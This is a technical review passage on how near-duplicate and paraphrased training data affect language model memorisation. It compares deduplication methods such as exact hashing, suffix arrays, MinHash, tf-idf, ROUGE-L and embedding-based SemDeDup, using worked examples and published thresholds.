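One test kept the number of replaced tokens the same and varied how well the replacements fitted. Each replacement came either from the ten tokens that RoBERTa ranked most likely in that position, or at random from its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With ten tokens replaced, a variant was worth 0.65 of an exact copy if the replacements fitted and 0.54 if they were random. With 15 tokens replaced by ones that fitted, it was worth 0.52. Changing five more tokens therefore had a slightly larger effect than making all ten replacements random.

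This test is better at measuring whether coherence matters than whether meaning does, because a word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning, as when "rose" replaces "fell". In the 2024 experiment, Shilov and colleagues found that better-fitting replacements correlated with higher AUC, and they described semantic coherence as important. The later measurements show that coherence has a fairly small effect.

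In the other test, the researchers asked three language models to paraphrase each sequence nine times, then trained GPT-Neo on the original and the paraphrases. The table compares these paraphrases with variants made by replacing some of the original tokens with random ones. The overlap columns give the average number, out of roughly 100, of single tokens and four-token runs from the original that also appear in the variant.

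| Type of variant | Shared tokens | Shared four-token runs | Exact duplicate equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 37 | 8 | 0.13 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 56 | 16 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 73 | 29 | 0.34 |
| 25 random replacements | 88 | 33 | 0.29 |
| 20 random replacements | 90 | 42 | 0.34 |
| 15 random replacements | 93 | 53 | 0.43 |

Every paraphrase contributed less to memorisation than a variant with 15 random replacements, even though such a variant would often make little sense. Paraphrases that shared more wording with the original contributed more. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends mainly on similar wording, which they call syntactic similarity, and that meaning probably plays a limited role. In support of this, fuzzy duplicates of near-nonsense sequences contributed about as much as those of ordinary text, although the original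 sequences had hardly any meaning to retain.

The table doesn't rule out an effect of meaning. GPT-4o's paraphrases share fewer tokens and fewer four-token runs with the original than variants with 25 random replacements do, yet they contributed more to memorisation. Shared meaning could explain the difference. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have left some stretches intact and rewritten others, since long unbroken stretches help memorisation. Deleting tokens only from the beginning or end of a sequence reduced a variant's contribution less than deleting the same number throughout.

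The experiments used models with up to 2.7 billion parameters and trained them further on a small set of books, rather than fully pretraining them on the test sequences. The researchers acknowledge that the balance between wording and meaning could differ in larger models trained from scratch.

### When meaning starts to count

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that this balance does change. They studied semantic duplicates, which are texts with the same meaning in different words, such as translations. They compared the gradients that two versions of a text produced in a model, rather than testing whether the model remembered the text.

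Researchers calculated the gradient for each of 1,000 educational web pages across all of a model's parameters. They did the same for altered versions of each page, including translations into Chinese, French and German, then calculated the cosine between the original's gradient and each altered version's. A cosine of 1 means both versions would move the parameters in exactly the same direction. For comparison, they calculated the cosine for pairs of unrelated English pages.

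In weaker models, the gradients of a page and some of its altered versions were no more similar than those of two unrelated English pages, and sometimes less similar. Superficial features such as language and capitalisation affected the gradients more than the content did. In more capable models, a page's gradient was consistently more similar to those of its altered versions than to those of unrelated pages. The same change occurred as a single model was trained, and larger models reached a given level in fewer training steps.

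Kazdan and colleagues therefore define duplicates in terms of a particular model. Two documents are effective duplicates if the cosine between their gradients is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance. With ε = 0.1, for instance, the cosine must be at least 0.9. An English page and its French translation could be effective duplicates for one model but not for another. Their gradients can also be more similar than those of two unrelated pages without meeting this much stricter condition.

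They also estimate how much independent information a collection with repeated meanings contains. Their model divides each gradient into a part common to all text, a part that depends on the document's meaning, and a part that depends on its wording. They leave out the common part and write ρ for the meaning's share of the rest, measured by squared size. If ρ is 0, two versions of the same content have nothing in common as training examples, and if it is 1, they are equivalent to exact copies. The effective number of documents is then

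n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K_eff),

where n is the actual number of documents and K_eff is the effective number of different meanings. If all meanings are equally common, K_eff is simply how many there are. Otherwise it is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. For example, three meanings with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give a K_eff of 1 ÷ 0.375, or about 2.7, because one of them dominates.

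Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents and 1,000 equally common meanings. Each document then has about ten others with the same meaning, since 9,999 ÷ 1,000 is close to 10. If ρ is 0.1, these ten add 0.1 each to the denominator, which becomes about 2, and the collection is equivalent to about 5,000 independent documents. If ρ is 0.8, the denominator is about 9 and the collection is equivalent to about 1,100. Adding more documents with the same 1,000 meanings cannot raise this number above 1,250, which is K_eff ÷ ρ. The same data is therefore more repetitive for a model that responds more strongly to meaning.

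The evidence that semantic duplicates harm training is weaker than the evidence on gradients. Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of limited size, and found that a small pool increased the loss more at larger training budgets. These models were too small to recognise semantic duplicates, so the researchers used exact repeats as a stand-in. They acknowledge that although the experiment shows exact repetition hurts larger models more, it doesn't show whether paraphrases or translations would have the same effect.

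### How both findings can be true

The two studies have consistent findings on small models. Kazdan and colleagues found that surface features dominate the gradients of weaker models, and Shilov and colleagues found that shared wording accounts for most of what their small models memorised. The fine-tuned models in the GPT-2 study had only 124 million parameters, so it made sense to compare documents by their words.

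The studies' results for more capable models do not directly contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model had retained one particular sequence of 100 tokens. Kazdan and colleagues measured the direction in which a whole document moves the parameters. Training on a French statement that natural killer cells are a first line of defence against viruses could make every English way of saying so slightly more probable. The gradients of the French and English versions would then be similar. But word-for-word copying requires one English wording to become much more probable than the alternatives, and training on the French text would do little to cause that.

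The Hubble project provides evidence on both kinds of memory. In one test, Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, inserted only one sentence from each pair into the pretraining data, and checked which sentence the models assigned a higher probability. With as few as four copies in the data, the models assigned the inserted sentence a higher probability more often than chance. Since both sentences have the same meaning, the difference must come from memory of the wording.

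Wei and colleagues also trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on paraphrases, using GPT-4.1 mini to write several versions of each invented biography and of questions from a standard test called MMLU. They could still extract personal details from models trained on the paraphrased biographies, and they report that these models' memory was robust across paraphrases. Models of these sizes can therefore learn a fact from differently worded texts and produce it in response to yet another wording.

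This may be memory of specific words as well as meaning. A paraphrased biography has to keep the person's name and email address, even if everything between them changes. This may resemble the experiment in which Shilov and colleagues put random tokens between intact runs of text, and the model still partly linked the runs. The biographies therefore show that rewording does not protect personal details, but they don't show how much a model memorises through meaning when the important words change too.

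### What this implies for removal

For verbatim reuse, the evidence favours removing documents with similar wording. By the figures for GPT-Neo, a passage plus nine variants that each have ten tokens replaced has about the same effect as 6.8 exact copies. A filter that looks only for identical passages would keep all ten, while one that finds similar wording and keeps a single version would reduce the total to one copy. Missing nine paraphrases like those by Llama 3 8B would matter much less, since they bring the total to only about 2.2 copies. With nine like GPT-4o's, the total is about 4.1 because they keep more of the original wording.

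These values apply to passages of 100 tokens, whereas the removal method in the GPT-2 study compares whole documents. That method can miss repeated passages, such as a licence notice shared by two papers that have little else in common. In SlimPajama, many passages still occur a thousand times or more after near-identical documents were removed.

Removing documents with similar meanings is harder to justify for a small model. In the example with 10,000 documents and 1,000 meanings, keeping one document per meaning leaves 1,000. If ρ is 0.1, the full collection holds as much information as about 5,000 independent documents, so the removal discards about four-fifths of that information. If ρ is 0.8, it discards only about a tenth. A more capable model should therefore lose less from such removal, which may also do more to prevent it from repeating the same content in new words. This last benefit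 is a plausible inference, because neither study measured paraphrase or idea reuse in ordinary output.

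## Finding examples with similar wording

Removing documents with similar wording requires a way to find them. A collection of 200,000 documents contains about 20 billion pairs, so the method has to be cheap as well as accurate. The usual methods range from matching identical text to scoring how many words two texts share, and they can classify the same pair differently. Three invented one-sentence abstracts show how:

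- Original: "We tested whether masks slow the spread of influenza in crowded schools and found that daily use halved infections among younger children."
- Light edit: the same sentence with "regular use" instead of "daily use".
- Paraphrase: "Influenza infections among younger children fell by half when pupils in packed classrooms wore masks each day."

The light edit changes one word out of 22. The paraphrase reports the same finding but shares only seven words with the original.

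### Identical text

Exact matching is the strictest method. A program converts each example into a hash, a short code that is always the same for identical texts and almost never the same for different ones. It stores the codes and discards any example whose code it has already stored. This takes one pass through the data, without comparing examples in pairs.

*Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Schelpe, 2026) defines a match as two texts of the same length in which every byte agrees, so a single extra comma prevents a match. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found two copies of a news sentence that differed only by a comma after "1979". Stripping punctuation before hashing would catch that pair but not the light edit, so exact matching keeps all three abstracts.

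Some developers hash only part of each document, such as the first 100 characters of each article in RealNews, a collection of 31 million news articles. This catches articles that differ only after that point, but misses a copy that starts with a photo caption, for example. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues still found near-duplicates for 13.6% of the articles in RealNews.

### Shared strings of 50 tokens

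A program can use a suffix array to find passages that two examples share, even if the rest of their text is different. It joins all the examples into one long sequence and sorts the sequence's suffixes alphabetically. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end. For "banana", the order is *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na*, *nana*. Suffixes that begin with the same string end up next to each other, as *ana* and *anana* do, so the program only has to compare neighbours. Where two neighbours share at least their first 50 tokens, it deletes the shared string from one example and keeps the rest.

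Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found no false positives when they inspected 25-token matches by hand, but cautiously set the minimum match length at 50 tokens. On a machine with 96 processor cores, their program handled 4 gigabytes of Wikipedia text in 2.3 minutes. For C4, a 350-gigabyte collection of web pages, building the suffix array took almost 12 hours and 1.5 terabytes of storage. Fine-tuning collections are usually much closer in size to the Wikipedia example, so time and storage are rarely obstacles.

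This method suits text like the BMJ licence notice but works poorly on short examples. The original abstract and the light edit share a run of 15 words, far below the minimum, and 90% of the examples in the news-sentence collection had fewer than 50 tokens. The method can also miss examples built from a template. C4 contains flight advertisements that are identical except for the cities, months and number of flights per week, and these differences can break up every long matching string.

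Deleting part of an example can cause damage too. In *UnifiedCrawl* (2024), some documents became so short that the researchers discarded them. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues warn that credit lines often repeat across documents, so deleting repeated text could remove the credit and leave the borrowed text.

### Overlapping n-grams and MinHash

Jaccard similarity tolerates scattered changes. The program lists the distinct n-grams in each document and divides the number that both lists contain by the number that appear in either:

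J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The original abstract has 20 three-word runs. The changed word belongs to three of them, so the light edit shares 17 runs with the original, and the two texts contain 23 distinct runs in total. Their similarity is 17/23, or 0.74. The similarity between the paraphrase and the original is 2/33, or 0.06. A threshold of 0.8 therefore keeps all three abstracts, even though the light edit differs from the original by only one word.

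Longer n-grams make the score even more sensitive to small edits. With five-word runs, the light edit's score falls to 0.57. In a long document, changing just one isolated word in every 45 lowers the score to about 0.8. A copy with every tenth word replaced would score no more than about 0.4, yet Shilov and colleagues found that such copies still had about 65% of an exact copy's effect on memorisation. A Jaccard filter with a high threshold can therefore miss many near-duplicates that contribute to memorisation.

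Calculating the Jaccard similarity of every pair of documents would take too long on a large collection, so MinHash estimates it from a short signature for each document. To make the signature, the program applies a hash function to every n-gram in the document, keeps only the smallest value, and repeats this with other hash functions. For any one function, each n-gram in two documents' combined set is equally likely to have the smallest value. The documents' smallest values match if that n-gram is in both, so the probability of a match is the Jaccard similarity. The share of values that match therefore estimates the similarity. With 100 hash functions, the standard error at a similarity of 0.8 is 0.04.

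Comparing all the signatures would still mean comparing every pair, so the program divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* values. Two documents become a candidate pair if all the values agree in at least one band. If their similarity is *s*, a given band agrees with probability s^r, and all *b* bands fail to agree with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance that the program flags the pair is therefore

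1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With *r* = 5 and *b* = 20, the program flags a pair with a similarity of 0.8 with a probability above 0.999, and one with a similarity of 0.4 with a probability of about 0.19. Published settings differ widely. *FineWeb2* (2025) uses 14 bands of 8 for web pages in many languages, and *Zyda* (2024), another pretraining collection, uses 9 bands of 13 for a threshold of 0.8. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues used 450 bands of 20. The formula gives these probabilities:

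| Setting | Hash values per document | *s* = 0.4 | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bands of 5 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.80 | >0.999 | >0.999 |
| *FineWeb2*, 14 bands of 8 | 112 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.92 | >0.999 |
| *Zyda*, 9 bands of 13 | 117 | <0.001 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 450 bands of 20 | 9,000 | <0.001 | 0.02 | 0.99 | >0.999 |

With 20 bands of 5, the program flags most pairs at a similarity of 0.6, so a developer who wants a threshold of 0.8 has to check the candidates afterwards. For example, the light edit has a similarity of 0.74 and a 0.99 probability of being flagged, so deleting every flagged document would almost certainly remove it. Calculating the true Jaccard score first would let the developer keep it. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues required a true Jaccard score above 0.8 and then an edit similarity above 0.8, a string score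 like the one Barbero and colleagues used. Even with 9,000 hash values per document, processing C4 took about 41.5 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of the energy for training one of their 1.5-billion-parameter models.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues also compared the two methods' effects on pretrained models. When a model trained for one pass on the original C4 generated text without a prompt, 1.93% of its tokens were part of 50-token strings copied from the training data. Deduplicating C4 with MinHash lowered this to 0.19%, and deduplicating it with suffix arrays lowered it to 0.14%. This test somewhat favours suffix arrays because it counts the same kind of string that the suffix-array method deletes.

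A simpler approach is to count n-grams across the whole collection instead of comparing pairs of documents. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) discarded any model-written training document containing a five-word run found in more than 5% of the documents. This works for a chat model's stock phrases, but it would probably discard much of a collection of patent claims, where "the method of claim 1" is a common five-word run.

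### Weighted word counts

Tf-idf cosine, which Lee and colleagues used with a threshold of 0.8 on COVID-19 papers, ignores word order altogether. The program gives each word *t* in document *d* a weight. In the standard version, this is

w(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t)),

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, *N* is the number of documents, and df is the number of documents that contain the word. A word found in every document gets a weight of zero. The similarity of two documents is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights:

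cos(A, B) = Σ w(t, A) w(t, B) / (√Σ w(t, A)² × √Σ w(t, B)²).

Suppose the three abstracts belong to a collection of 10,000. Function words such as "the" and "among" occur in all 10,000 abstracts, so their weight is 0. Every other word occurs in 100, so its weight is ln 100, or about 4.6. The original and the light edit have 14 weighted words each and share 13, which gives a cosine of 13/14, or 0.93. The paraphrase has 12 weighted words and shares five with the original, so the cosine is 5/√(14 × 12), or 0.39. A threshold of 0.8 now removes the light edit.

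The score depends on the rest of the collection, so adding or removing documents can move a pair across the threshold. If half of the 10,000 abstracts mentioned masks, influenza, infections, schools and children, those words would have little weight, and the paraphrase's score would drop from 0.39 to 0.13 without a change to either text. Because the program ignores word order, it catches a copy with its sentences rearranged, but it also gives a perfect score to the contradictory statements "masks reduced infections, not absences" and "masks reduced absences, not infections".

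Scoring every pair takes the most computation. Programs can skip pairs that share no weighted words, but almost any two papers on the same disease share some. Two long papers on the same narrow subject can score highly because they share vocabulary, even if neither copies a sentence from the other.

### The ROUGE-L filter for instructions

Developers who generate instruction data with a language model commonly use ROUGE-L, a score built on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form, with equal weight on the two texts, the score is

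ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n),

where LCS is the length of that sequence and *m* and *n* are the lengths of the texts. The original and the light edit have 21 words in common in the same order, so their score is 42/44, or 0.95. For the paraphrase, the longest sequence is "influenza infections among younger children", and the score is 10/39, or 0.26.

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3 write more. They added a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score with every existing instruction was below 0.7. The final set had 52,445 instructions, which implies about 1.4 billion comparisons among the accepted instructions alone. This was feasible because instructions averaged only 16 words. Comparing whole documents would take far longer, since the number of steps needed to compute ROUGE-L is usually proportional to the product of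 the two texts' lengths.

Two short instructions can also differ by only one word and ask for different things. "Translate this sentence into French" and "Translate this sentence into German" score 0.8, so a threshold of 0.7 rejects the second. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports that this threshold discards about half of all generated instructions, and raises it to 0.85 to keep more of them. *SeRL* (2025) still uses 0.7. Both papers filter instructions to make them more varied, rather than to reduce reuse.

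| Method | Original and light edit | Original and paraphrase | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Different | Different | Neither |
| Longest shared string, minimum 50 tokens | 15 words | 4 words | Neither |
| Jaccard, three-word runs, threshold 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.06 | Neither |
| Tf-idf cosine, threshold 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.39 | Light edit |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.26 | Light edit |

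The light edit and the paraphrase get the same scores as the original and the paraphrase, so no method here removes that pair either. A threshold of 0.8 means different things for different methods, so a developer who changes the method needs to choose the threshold again by reading pairs that score close to it.

### Grammatical patterns

Research on duplicates often calls similar wording "syntactic" similarity, which suggests grammar. Lee and colleagues describe the documents they removed as "syntactically or semantically similar", but tf-idf cosine similarity doesn't measure sentence structure.

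A few researchers compare grammar. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, labelled every word with its part of speech and looked for frequent sequences of four to eight labels, which they call templates. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

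In film-review summaries, an average of 95% of model outputs contained at least one common six-label template, compared with 38% of human-written texts. Shaib and colleagues also tested memorisation by giving the open model OLMo-7B the beginnings of passages that recur in its training data. The continuation matched the original word for word in 5.3% of cases, and label for label in 6.4%. In one case that matched only by label, a passage about industrial rents, the model kept the sentences but changed the prices. The light edit would also match its original label for label, because "daily" and "regular" are both adjectives.

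No published study appears to have used part-of-speech templates to filter fine-tuning data, either to reduce reuse or for another purpose. Related work stops short of it or has a different aim:

- *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) and *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) use grammatical patterns to measure how varied a training set is.
- *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) comes closest to filtering. The researchers wrote paraphrases of the questions they wanted a model to unlearn, and dropped paraphrases that were too similar in structure, such as those with a single change in word order.
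- Oren, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Finding needles in a haystack*, chose training examples with varied structures for models that translate sentences into programs. About 5,000 of these examples worked as well as a million random ones. *Structurally Diverse Sampling for Sample-Efficient Training and Comprehensive Evaluation* (2022) made similar selections for fine-tuning, again to learn more from fewer examples.

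In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and Sagun (2025) give a different reason to vary grammar. They found that models can associate a sentence pattern with a subject area so strongly that the association overrides the prompt's meaning. They call for more varied syntax within each area.

Short templates would make a poor filter for reuse because they are normal in formal writing. Among human-written summaries of medical evidence, 83% contained a common six-label template, so deleting every document with a template would remove most of them. Matching much longer label sequences could be more useful, since two unrelated passages are unlikely to have the same 50 labels in a row.

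### Prompts, responses or whole conversations

It is natural to compare papers or patent claims by document or by passage. Chat data also has prompts and responses, which can repeat at different rates. In the data for *CriticGen* (2026), the questions varied less in wording than the answers because they followed similar forms. A filter that compares only questions would delete some examples with distinct answers.

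It would also miss repeated answers to different questions, which matter more for reuse. Wang and colleagues compared instructions, but when they fine-tuned GPT-3 they gave the prompt no weight in the loss, so the model learned to produce only the responses. If two differently worded instructions had the same long response, both would pass their filter, and the model would train on that response twice. Comparing responses protects more directly against reuse in a model trained this way. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) instead aims to train models that write like users, so it makes sense that the researchers compared users' first prompts.

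Comparing whole conversations gives too much weight to their longest parts. If two conversations begin with the same 400 words of instructions and each continues with 50 words that the other lacks, their Jaccard similarity is about 400/500, or 0.8. Conversely, a short prompt that thousands of conversations share hardly affects the score if the responses are long.

Real chat logs contain many near-identical prompts. Schelpe tested 13,197 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Exact matching found 5.81% duplicates, and MinHash, with three-word runs and a similarity threshold of 0.9, found 31.32%, more than five times as many. The paper is unclear about whether these are percentages of all the prompts. The test used only 64 hash functions, so some of the MinHash matches probably had a true similarity slightly below 0.9. Schelpe's company makes exact-matching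 software, and the paper is about text that a model retrieves while answering, not about fine-tuning.

Other work on WildChat also found extensive repetition. *Flipping the Dialogue* counted seven-word runs in first prompts and found one template in 81,196 conversations. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) used MinHash to reduce about 990,000 conversations to about 520,000. Some of the removed conversations may have had quite different responses. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, avoids MinHash for a similar reason, since prompts that follow one template can still describe different images.

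### Chains of near-duplicates and the copy to keep

Document A can match B, and B can match C, even when A and C are too different to match. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues link each matching pair and put all linked documents in one group, as does *Zyda*, so A, B and C end up together. If both links have a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, A and C are guaranteed a similarity of only 0.6, and longer chains guarantee less. In C4, most groups were single pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 members and the largest had 250,933. Keeping only one document from a group that large could remove text that has little in common with it.

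The Self-Instruct procedure avoids long chains by comparing each new example only with those already kept, but the result depends on the order of the examples. Suppose B is similar to both A and C, which aren't similar to each other. If A comes first, the program keeps A, rejects B and keeps C. If B comes first, it rejects both A and C. Sorting the examples by quality first at least means the program keeps the better example in a similar pair.

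Keeping any one version has much the same effect on copying, but the choice can matter for other reasons. The longest version may include a licence notice, and a shorter one may lack the author's name. When a text appeared in both the training data and the test or validation data, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues deleted the training copy and kept the other, so that they would not evaluate the model on text it had trained on. Lee and colleagues report how many COVID-19 papers they removed but not how they chose which copy to keep.

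*FineWeb2* keeps one document from each group of duplicates and later repeats some of the surviving documents, taking into account how many duplicates each originally had. Repeating documents can improve a pretrained model, but a developer trying to reduce reuse should avoid it because it restores some of the repetition the filter removed.

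## Finding examples with similar meaning

None of the methods based on wording removes the paraphrased abstract about masks, although it reports the same finding as the original. Developers find such pairs by comparing embeddings, usually with SemDeDup or a variation on it. They mostly do this to improve training data or make training cheaper, and the evidence that it reduces text reuse is indirect.

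### From text to a similarity score

Several of the projects below compute embeddings with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small open model that turns any text into 384 numbers. Its makers trained it on pairs of related sentences to give related sentences similar embeddings and unrelated sentences different ones. Two texts can therefore have similar embeddings without sharing any words.

The similarity score is the cosine between two embeddings, calculated with the same formula as for tf-idf weights. Suppose embeddings had only two values, and three texts had the embeddings A = (0.8, 0.6), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0.8, −0.6). Each has a length of 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching values. For A and B it is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and for A and C it is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Many papers give the threshold as a cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, so a distance of 0.1 means a similarity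 of 0.9.

A single value in an embedding has no plain meaning, unlike a tf-idf weight, which belongs to a particular word. If two examples have a similarity score of 0.96, a developer can't tell from their embeddings whether the score comes from their subject, format or content.

### SemDeDup

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, introduced the standard procedure, mainly for large collections of images from the web. It has four steps:

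1. Compute an embedding for every example.
2. Sort the embeddings into *k* clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts with *k* centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters settle.
3. Calculate the cosine for every pair within each cluster, and treat pairs above a threshold as duplicates.
4. Keep one example from each group of duplicates, the one least similar to the cluster's centre, and delete the rest.

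Clustering reduces the number of pairs to compare. If k-means splits 200,000 examples into 1,000 equal clusters of 200, each cluster has 19,900 pairs, for a total of about 20 million instead of 20 billion.

Clustering also requires comparisons, though. Each round of k-means compares 200,000 embeddings with 1,000 centres, which is 200 million comparisons, so 100 rounds would take as many as scoring every pair. For a typical fine-tuning collection, a developer could therefore skip the clusters and score every pair on a graphics processor. The saving matters much more for a collection as large as the 440 million images that Abbas and colleagues used. Using 50,000 clusters reduced the number of comparisons between images from 1.9 × 10^17 to 4.6 × 10^12, and the whole procedure took less than 1% of the computing time needed to train the model.

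Clustering also misses some duplicates, because the program never compares similar examples in different clusters. Abbas and colleagues tried 10,000, 50,000 and 70,000 clusters and found almost no difference in the accuracy of the image model they trained afterwards. But a few missed copies could matter more for reuse than for accuracy. *Fine-T2I* looks for missed duplicates in a second pass across its 128 groups of prompts.

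Abbas and colleagues ran the method on a tenth of the clusters and adjusted the threshold until the target share of the data remained. Setting a target size makes sense for someone with a fixed training budget, but a developer trying to reduce reuse has no reason to prefer one size over another.

They also tested SemDeDup on text from C4, the web collection that Lee, Ippolito and colleagues had deduplicated with MinHash. Small language models trained on the 80% of C4 that SemDeDup kept had about the same perplexity as models trained on the 96% that MinHash kept. Training for longer on the reduced data matched the results of training on the full dataset with 10 to 15% less computation.

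At a strict threshold, SemDeDup mostly removed templated pages in which only a place or a name changed. At looser thresholds, it also removed pages that shared a subject but little wording, such as many different advertisements for Nike shoes.

### Semantic filtering in fine-tuning recipes

Meta adapted the method to chat data, as it describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its researchers clustered complete dialogues using RoBERTa. They gave each dialogue a quality score and a difficulty score, multiplied the two, and sorted each cluster by the result. Starting from the top, they kept a dialogue *x* only if

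max cos(*x*, *s*) < τ, over all dialogues *s* already kept in that cluster,

where τ is the threshold. This is a greedy selection, since the program never goes back on an earlier choice. It works like the Self-Instruct filter, but with embeddings in place of ROUGE-L and with the scores setting the order. SemDeDup keeps the most unusual member of a group, whereas Meta's version keeps the one with the highest score. Meta's stated aim was to remove low-quality examples and improve the model's performance.

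More recent reports vary in whether they compare meaning at all, and in what they compare:

- Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, follow SemDeDup closely. They embed prompts with an 8-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 family, split them into 100 clusters and use a threshold of 0.9. They keep the prompts closest to the centre, the opposite of the original rule. The aim is to reduce redundancy and the typical flaws of model-written data.
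- *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), from the Chinese company ZTE, uses matching n-grams to remove duplicate prompts and a large language model to reject poor ones, including those with "semantic repetition". Embeddings come in later, when the developers sample from clusters to get a varied and balanced dataset.
- *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes filters for malformed examples, for reasoning that repeats itself and for political slant. These filters look at each example separately, so they don't remove similar examples.
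- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes removing semantic duplicates from the pretraining data, to get more value from each token.
- *STAR-1* (2025), a small dataset for safety training, applies three filters in turn: n-gram matching, tf-idf cosine with a threshold of 0.6, and embeddings with a threshold of 0.7. The aims are quality and less redundancy. The filters also remove training examples that resemble test questions.

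These descriptions all explain the filtering in terms of quality, variety or efficiency, and none mentions copying. These goals affect the design. Hayrapetyan and colleagues compare only prompts, which helps to vary the questions but leaves repeated answers in place. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data, instead chooses which fields to compare based on the type of training. It also saves its embeddings between runs, so developers can compare newly added examples with the old ones.

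### The same threshold can mean different things

A cosine of 0.9 indicates different degrees of similarity in different embedding models. In an extreme example, *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) scored chat models' answers with RoBERTa-large and found an average cosine above 0.99 for every model, even though the wording overlapped little and MoverScore, another measure of meaning, gave only 51 to 53%. RoBERTa, which was not trained to compare whole texts, probably gives high scores to almost any two English passages, though the paper interprets the cosine as a sign of near-perfect agreement. A filter using these embeddings and a threshold of 0.9 would delete nearly everything.

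The documentation for NVIDIA's data-preparation tool NeMo Curator recommends models trained to produce sentence embeddings and advises against general text-writing models such as OPT, which Abbas and colleagues used on C4.

Researchers must still choose a similarity threshold after they choose a suitable model. Projects that used the same model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, include *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which trains a model on web pages about manufacturing, and *T-DIG* (2026), which selects prompts for image generation.

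| Project | Material | Cosine threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's example settings | General text | 0.99 |
| *ManufactuBERT* | Web pages | 0.85 |
| *STAR-1* | Safety examples | 0.70 |
| *T-DIG* | Image prompts | 0.65 |

*T-DIG* groups prompts with a different clustering algorithm, so its threshold is not exactly equivalent to the others. Of 82,861 prompts, a threshold of 0.85 left 53,202 and 0.55 left 12,070. Its developers read samples of merged prompts at each threshold and found mistakes every time. They chose 0.65, which left 23,020 prompts, because it covered a broad range of topics.

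A fixed threshold tends to remove a larger share of a larger collection, because each example is likely to have a more similar nearest neighbour. Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million educational web pages and measured how similar each page was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. Average similarity rose with sample size, slowly at first and then much faster in samples of more than about 10 million pages. In a collection written entirely by language models, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size, which matters for fine-tuning because much instruction data is now model-written.

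### Similar scores for different content

Even pairs with very high similarity scores may not be duplicates. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether pairs of web pages scoring between 0.90 and 1.00 were duplicates. They tested four embedding models and rejected one, jina-v3, partly because it gave too much weight to how a page begins. With their preferred model, GPT-4o classified 37.5% of pairs scoring 0.99 or more as non-duplicates, compared with 54.5% of those scoring 0.95 to 0.96 and 85% of those scoring 0.90 to 0.92.

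These figures are probably worse than a developer would see on unfiltered data, because Li and colleagues had already removed pages with similar wording, which are the easiest duplicates to recognise. They also depend on how strictly GPT-4o classified documents as duplicates. Still, they show that using a threshold of 0.9 can delete many documents that merely resemble each other.

Texts on the same subject are often wrongly matched. If one abstract reports that masks reduced influenza infections and another reports that they did not, the two could share a setting and vocabulary as well as a subject, so their embeddings would probably be similar despite the opposite findings. Such errors are especially likely in specialised fields, where documents share many terms.

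One remedy is to use embeddings only to find candidates. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), researchers did this to remove test questions that asked for a fact already in the training data. For each test question, they took the ten most similar training questions and kept those with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A 72-billion-parameter language model then decided whether each of these asked for the same fact as the test question. Two questions about the same person counted as different if they asked for different details. A developer could check fine-tuning examples in the same way, but ten candidates for each of 200,000 examples would require up to 2 million judgements.

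Li and colleagues found a remedy that needs fewer resources. They add up points for all of a page's matches in a cluster and delete the page only if the total exceeds 10. A match of 0.99 or more is worth 8 points, and weaker matches are worth less. This lowered the error rate for the highest scores from 37.5% to 28%. A page with only one close match always survives, but this is tolerable when the goal is to reduce reuse, because large groups of similar documents add far more repetition than isolated pairs.

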